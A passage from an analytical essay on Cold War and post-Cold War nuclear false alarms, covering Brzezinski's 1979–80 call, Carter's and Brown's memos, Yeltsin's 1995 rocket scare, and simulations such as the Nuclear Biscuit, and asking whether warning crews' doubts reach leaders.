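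Having watched many exercises, Winnefeld expects presidents to be uncertain during a warning. His proposal would let them choose a delay instead of launching immediately or doing nothing. But he reserves immediate launch for a president who is certain, and that president could still be wrong. If officers have settled their doubts before the call and report only "high confidence," the president may see no reason to delay.

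## What leaders, and people playing them, did when told of an attack

No American president is publicly known to have had to decide whether to fire during a false alarm. Blair reported that recent presidents had been told of ambiguous threats that were still developing, but their reactions are not public. The best-known false alarms to reach a leader or senior adviser while still in progress are one telephoned to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and one in 1995 that reached the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Researchers have tried to learn more by having other people play the president.

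### The call that stopped at Brzezinski

Brzezinski told the story to Robert Gates, a colleague on the National Security Council staff who later ran the CIA. Gates published it in 1996, and the National Security Archive reproduces the passage. Odom, the military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski thought President Carter would have only minutes to order retaliation, but did not phone him at once. He told Odom to call back once he had confirmed the launch and the intended targets, and to make sure Strategic Air Command (SAC) was launching its planes.

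When Odom called back, the number had risen to 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time and said that the other warning systems showed no launches.

Brzezinski was right to ask for confirmation, but the second call didn't provide any, because its larger number came from the same false data as the first. The crews of June 1980 treated jumping numbers as a sign of a fault, but Brzezinski got only two figures by telephone, several minutes apart, and took the second to mean an all-out attack.

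He waited to hear more rather than simply deferring. But according to Gates, he was already convinced the United States had to hit back. As far as the story goes, he never asked whether any satellite or radar had detected a missile. Odom brought him that information on the third call.

Carter was never asked for a decision, but had the third call come two minutes later, he would have heard about the attack from an adviser he knew well, who believed it was real and wanted to retaliate. He might also have heard before NORAD gave its formal assessment, because a national security adviser can phone the president without waiting for a Missile Attack Conference. A warning can therefore reach a president outside the official procedure, with fewer checks.

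### Which night it was

Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes that somebody had put into the computer. This suggests the call came during the mass-raid alarm of 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave it in 2012. *World War Three, by Mistake*, an extract on Chorus.fm from an article by Eric Schlosser, has almost the same story but starts with 220 missiles and gives the cause as the 46-cent chip, which would date the call to 3 June 1980.

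| Detail of the story | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three in the morning | Histories commonly put the alarm at 8:50 a.m. | The alarm ran from 2:25 to about 2:58 a.m. in Washington |
| First 220 or 250 missiles | More than 200 submarine-launched missiles | 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 ICBMs |
| Then 2,200 missiles | About 1,400 on the screens | 2,020 ICBMs |
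| Cause | A software test with a simulated attack | A faulty chip |

June fits better, and the hour is the best evidence for it. Years later, a person may confuse two numbers or two causes but is less likely to imagine having been woken in the night. The second figure also fits June if someone added 200 submarine-launched missiles to 2,020 ICBMs and rounded the total, though that is a guess. Brzezinski or Gates could easily have attached the better-known explanation from November to a call that came in June.

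There is some evidence against June as the date when Odom woke Brzezinski three times. A National Security Archive headline quotes Odom on the June conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." If Odom wrote this to Brzezinski, it would be odd for him not to mention having woken him three times that night.

The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) concerns a third night, that of the Mount Hebo alarm on 3 October 1979, when the display showed one missile. This night can be ruled out because Odom wrote in a memo to Brzezinski that day that the switchboard *could* have put him on the line, so it evidently had not.

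The date affects what the story shows about doubt. Odom wrote in 1979 that the Pentagon alerted him two or three times a year. He probably meant Threat Assessment Conferences, which were about that rare, rather than the lower-level display conferences, which numbered in the thousands. On 3 June the Threat Assessment Conference began at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD, the command responsible for assessing the warning, had judged the information false. If Odom first heard of the alarm then, Brzezinski's ordeal began after NORAD had stopped believing in the attack.

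This reconstruction depends on two men's memories and on the June date, and somebody may have telephoned Odom earlier. If it is right, the call is the clearest known case of a crew's alarm being passed on without its doubt. Brzezinski heard the number of missiles within minutes, but the last thing he learned was that no sensor had detected them.

A June date for Brzezinski's call would also be consistent with what defense officials told reporters at the time of the November alarm. According to NTI, they said the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, which would be false if someone had woken Brzezinski that night.

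### What Carter learned about false alarms

Carter took more interest in the warning system than most accounts of these alarms suggest, and in January 1978 he visited the Pentagon's command center. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, wrote afterwards that the president seemed unaware of some of the warning satellites' weaknesses, though Odom had not heard every conversation. He also thought nobody had made clear to the visitors that the satellites record launches almost every day, which gave the military long experience of how reliable they were.

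During Carter's NMCC visit, Brzezinski asked how likely a false warning was. Two months later, in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that he need not read the details and summarized them: there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's confidence that an attack was under way had been "no" every time.

Seven false alarms in 18 years is about one every two and a half years. Yet NORAD spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater in 1980 that equipment faults alone might produce a false message two or three times a year. The two counts must use different definitions, but Carter could not have known this from Brzezinski's summary. A president who read it would learn that false alarms were rare and that NORAD had always recognized them, so he would have good reason to believe the first alarm that reached him.

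Five more false alarms followed between October 1979 and June 1980. NORAD again recognized them as false, but such alarms no longer seemed rare.

After the November alarm, Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter a written explanation. Brown thought the system had basically worked, but added that the incident "causes me real concern" and that much work remained. Odom drafted a covering note for Brzezinski to sign, which summarized this in one sentence saying the system had been "vindicated." The last layer of staff before the president thus removed most of Brown's concern.

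Carter disagreed with the summary. He wrote on Brown's report, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The full report was attached to the note, so Carter could form his own view. Reading it took a few minutes, which he would not have had during an alarm.

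Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, criticized Brown's report more harshly, calling it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and writing that it was impossible to figure out what had happened. Two senior readers therefore doubted the official account, and they formed those doubts themselves rather than inheriting them from the warning crews.

It is unclear whether "immediately" meant during the alarm or soon after it. A month earlier Odom had argued that a president on the line would have had only uncertain data. Carter's note suggests that he would rather have heard uncertain data than nothing, but he wrote it knowing that the alarm was false and that listening in would have done no harm.

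On 14 November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger." According to the National Security Archive, he was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told the top American leaders about it. A fairly junior official delivered the American reply on 4 December, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable." By then Carter had probably written a very similar complaint on Brown's report.

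News traveled faster in June 1980. Carter read a fact sheet about the 3 June alarm on the morning of the 5th and sent it back to the Pentagon with two questions. The copy published by the National Security Archive gives the cause as "as yet undetermined," so at least this doubt reached him. But it omits the two conferences and praises the staff at every command center. From the fact sheet alone, Carter could not have known that officers had escalated the alarm after NORAD had judged it false.

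### Brown's advice about human safeguards

Two days later, Brown gave Carter a fuller account in a memo of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He described three false warnings in two weeks, all from the same component. He wrote that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. But he was confident that there were enough safeguards to prevent irreversible action on inconclusive data. He meant the duty officers who compared the displays with the sensors.

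Brown's description of 3 June makes the night look more orderly than it was. In his memo, the Pentagon's officers raise the call to a Threat Assessment Conference and ask NORAD for an assessment, and NORAD replies that there is no attack. He left out NORAD's "all clear" at 2:28 and its judgement at 2:40, both of which came before the higher-level conference. He did tell Carter that the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. A reader might then wonder why they needed the conference, but would need the full timeline to see how odd the sequence was.

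Six days later, Brown (1980) gave a much stronger reassurance in *False Missile Alerts*. He wrote that the human safeguards would catch *all* false alerts, however they arose, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on "ambiguous computer information."

The change is partly explained by the second memo's purpose, which was to suggest how officials should answer questions from the public. A defense secretary is unlikely to propose telling reporters that the odds of accidental war are merely low. But Brown also sent the memo to the president as background, and Carter had no separate, franker estimate to compare it with. The first memo had called for being "brutally honest internally" while keeping publicity to a minimum, but the second gave the president the version meant for the public.

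Even taken literally, the promise is only that officers would refuse to act on warnings they regard as ambiguous, and so already doubt. A dangerous false alarm is one that looks unambiguous to the people judging it. The officers' success in June 1980 is good evidence that people can catch an obvious malfunction, but little evidence that they would catch a false alarm in which a satellite and a radar agree.

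Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, also thought the officials were too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that if a false alert had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, more nervous officers might have launched bombers or gone further. He criticized the habit of blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape for problems in the system's design. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, supports this criticism and attributes the problems to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's needs.

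By 12 July, Brown was warning Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. Carter wrote "OK" on the memo and put an exclamation mark beside the news that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. The record does not show whether he found the promise about human safeguards convincing, but he evidently read closely enough to notice that the explanation for the fault was incomplete.

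Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, and told Carter on 7 June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real warning. A president who learned from the 1980 false alarms that alarms are usually false might become harder to mislead but also slower to believe a real attack.

Odom, who had listened to several of these alarms as they happened, drew a different lesson than Brown did. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission, because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone." He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes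 provided by NORAD."

That summer Carter signed directives on nuclear targeting and on keeping the government running through an attack, although work on both had begun long before. Odom's doubts could influence them because policy takes months to make. His advice also shows that he expected little from doubt during the call itself. He proposed making it unnecessary for presidents to decide so fast, rather than making them better at questioning NORAD.

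### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. By the usual account, an early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected the rocket, and its flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Even a single missile could have begun a larger attack.

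The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the nuclear suitcases. Yeltsin talked to the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff while officers tracked the rocket. Within minutes they could tell that it was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Svalbard, as planned, about 24 minutes after launch. The next day Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the military leadership, who had tracked the missile from start to finish.

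So far as is publicly known, this is the only time that a live warning has led a head of state to use a nuclear suitcase. Analysts disagree about how close it came to a launch. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig and some other Russian specialists think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who has written on Russia's warning system with Podvig, pointed out that Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and would have shown that nothing was coming from there. Some Russians doubted the suitcase story itself, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and Yeltsin had good reason to want to look in command.

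The skeptics have the better case on how close Russia came to a launch. If the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes still applied, a leader who believed the alarm would at first have sent only a preliminary command, and no public evidence shows that Yeltsin did even that. The incident still matters because an alarm about a harmless rocket, which Norway had announced in advance, reached the president.

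Yeltsin's reaction is harder to classify. By his account, he contacted the military and watched, but neither doubted the warning nor ordered anything because of it. If his officers told him the rocket was harmless and he accepted this, he was deferring to them, and they were right. The incident does not show what he would have done if they had told him it was a missile.

It also helped that relations with Washington were much better than in 1983, so Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack that week. Even without that advantage, a single outcome would be weak evidence of good judgement, because a leader who would order a launch on nine out of ten such alarms would still let one in ten pass.

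### How presidents practice

If real alarms seldom reach presidents, exercises are the obvious way to prepare them. The no-notice Ivory Item series in the 1970s was supposed to test the emergency calls. In Odom's paraphrase, General Rogers told Odom's colleagues in 1978 that the series had improved matters "remarkably." Rogers thought going to war at that level would have worked rather poorly before then.

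Tests involving Carter himself seem to have mostly checked whether he could be reached by telephone. When he traveled, the White House's communications officer normally let the Pentagon make a test call within a day of his arrival. Brown also made test calls, and after the January 1978 visit Brzezinski assured Carter that Brown would in future check first whether the president was available. That took away the surprise, and the calls did not show how Carter would interpret news of an attack.

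In late 1979 Carter wrote on one of Brown's memos that he should have been "more thoroughly informed earlier," and asked when they could hold another exercise like the one the memo described. The Office of the Historian lists the memo among papers on mobilization, so the exercise was probably about preparing the country for war rather than judging a missile warning.

As far as is publicly known, Ronald Reagan was the last president to take part in a nuclear exercise, though governments can keep such exercises secret for decades. According to Thomas Reed, who was on Reagan's staff, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president in a large exercise in March 1982 and made the decisions. Reagan watched from the Situation Room, where the screens showed what a president would see as Soviet missiles destroyed the country.

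In a 1972 Soviet exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told an American interviewer some two decades later that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defense minister several times whether it was definitely only an exercise. If Danilevich's memory was accurate, Brezhnev had been told by people he trusted that this was a drill, but still doubted them when he had to act himself.

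This kind of doubt differs from Petrov's. Brezhnev had found no flaw in the information but dreaded being responsible for what followed. Such dread might be valuable in a false alarm, because it could make a leader ask again, but it would discourage retaliation against a real attack just as strongly.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

The most direct attempt to study a president's decision is the *Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, the political scientist who worked on the "Don't launch" option, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. It is named after the "biscuit", the card that carries the president's identity codes. The player takes the president's place, learns that 299 Russian missiles are on their way, and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to fire US land-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

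*The Nuclear Biscuit*, Princeton SGS's page on its own project, says the project aims to find out which retaliatory options people consider valid, and which information and advice influence them. Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 through experiments and controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals based in Washington. The page gives no sample sizes or results, though it says results were expected in 2024. Early accounts say most players chose an option that escalated the conflict.

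It would be easy to read this as evidence that people believe a missile warning when they are placed in a president's position. It may be, but a count of launches can't establish it. Suppose that players launch only if they believe the warning. The share who launch is then

share who believe the warning × share of believers who choose to launch.

If 60 percent of players launch, the other 40 percent may have believed the warning but objected to retaliating on moral or strategic grounds, or they may have doubted the evidence. These two explanations would imply nearly opposite answers to whether leaders inherit a crew's skepticism. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask players, before they chose, how likely they thought it was that the missiles were real.

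They would also need to vary the truth. These invented results show why:

| Group | Launches when the attack is real | Launches when the alarm is false | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 80% | Players retaliate whatever the evidence |
| B | 80% | 20% | Players can often tell the difference |
| C | 20% | 20% | Players are reluctant to launch, but no better than A at judging the alarm |

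Like the famous warning crews, players in group C would look wise if they faced only false alarms.

The setting may also make the warning more believable than it should be. Someone who puts on a headset for a simulation of nuclear war expects an attack, while a president woken at three in the morning may not. Suppose the evidence in a warning multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99. A player who began at even odds should then be 99 percent sure the attack is real, but a president who began by thinking that one such alarm in 1,000 is real should be only about 9 percent sure. Players who believe the warning may therefore be reasoning well about the game they are in.

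The players had fifteen minutes, while Blair described six minutes or less, so a real president might have less chance to raise doubts than they did. The scenario also involved 299 missiles, so it gives little evidence of what leaders would do if a warning showed one missile, or five.

Weiner and Kütt seem to have succeeded in making the experience disturbing. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, tried it and said that "you walk into that simulation and come out a changed person." Ivo Daalder, a former ambassador to NATO, called the situation it portrays "truly terrifying." Their reactions are evidence of its realism, but both men were volunteers at a demonstration, and being frightened does not necessarily make someone likely to catch a mistake. Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, also supported the project. Its support is a reason to rely more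 on the data than on the demonstrations, though not a reason to distrust the data.

Players know that nobody will die, which could bias the results either way. Launching is easier because the millions of people on the other side aren't real, but refusing is also easier because there are no dead Americans to answer for and no advisers who will remember that the president did nothing. Brezhnev's shaking hand suggests that the effect on launching could be large, since he hesitated at the prospect of a single real launch, even with dummy warheads.

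The students' inexperience is less of a problem than it would be in most simulations, because a president may know no more than they do about judging a missile warning and may never have rehearsed responding to one. Students are poor substitutes for pilots or radiologists, who have practiced for years. Policy professionals know more about the subject, so comparing them with the students could show whether general knowledge of nuclear policy makes people more inclined to question an alarm.

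### Wargames in which players distrust their own systems

Military and academic wargames involve more people and run for longer, but players in most of them don't have to decide whether a warning is real. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts played the decision-makers, and found that they were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The early accounts of the Nuclear Biscuit seem to contradict this, but Pauly's players faced a different question. They were mostly deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, with hours or days to talk, and had not been told that missiles would land in fifteen minutes.

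A game by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer comes closer to the problem of doubt. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) describes how 580 players acted as the leaders of an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some learned that their own nuclear command system had a weakness hackers might exploit, and some learned that they had a way to hack the rival's system. The researchers compared what the groups did.

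Uncertainty about their own command system did not immediately push players toward using nuclear weapons, though leaders who distrust their system might be expected to fire early, before they lose the ability to. The researchers worried more about players who had a way into the rival's system, because confidence in that access encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

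This is mildly reassuring about presidents who have general doubts about computers, but the game did not test whether anyone would reject a false warning. The weakness threatened the players' control over their own weapons, and a president could worry a great deal about whether an order will get through and still fully believe an attack assessment.

To address the weakness, some players instead wanted to give lower-ranking commanders launch authority in advance, or to automate part of the response, so that a cyberattack could not stop it. Both measures make sense to a leader who fears being cut off. But a launch in response to the next false alarm might then not need a leader's approval, and officers or software further down would have to catch the error.
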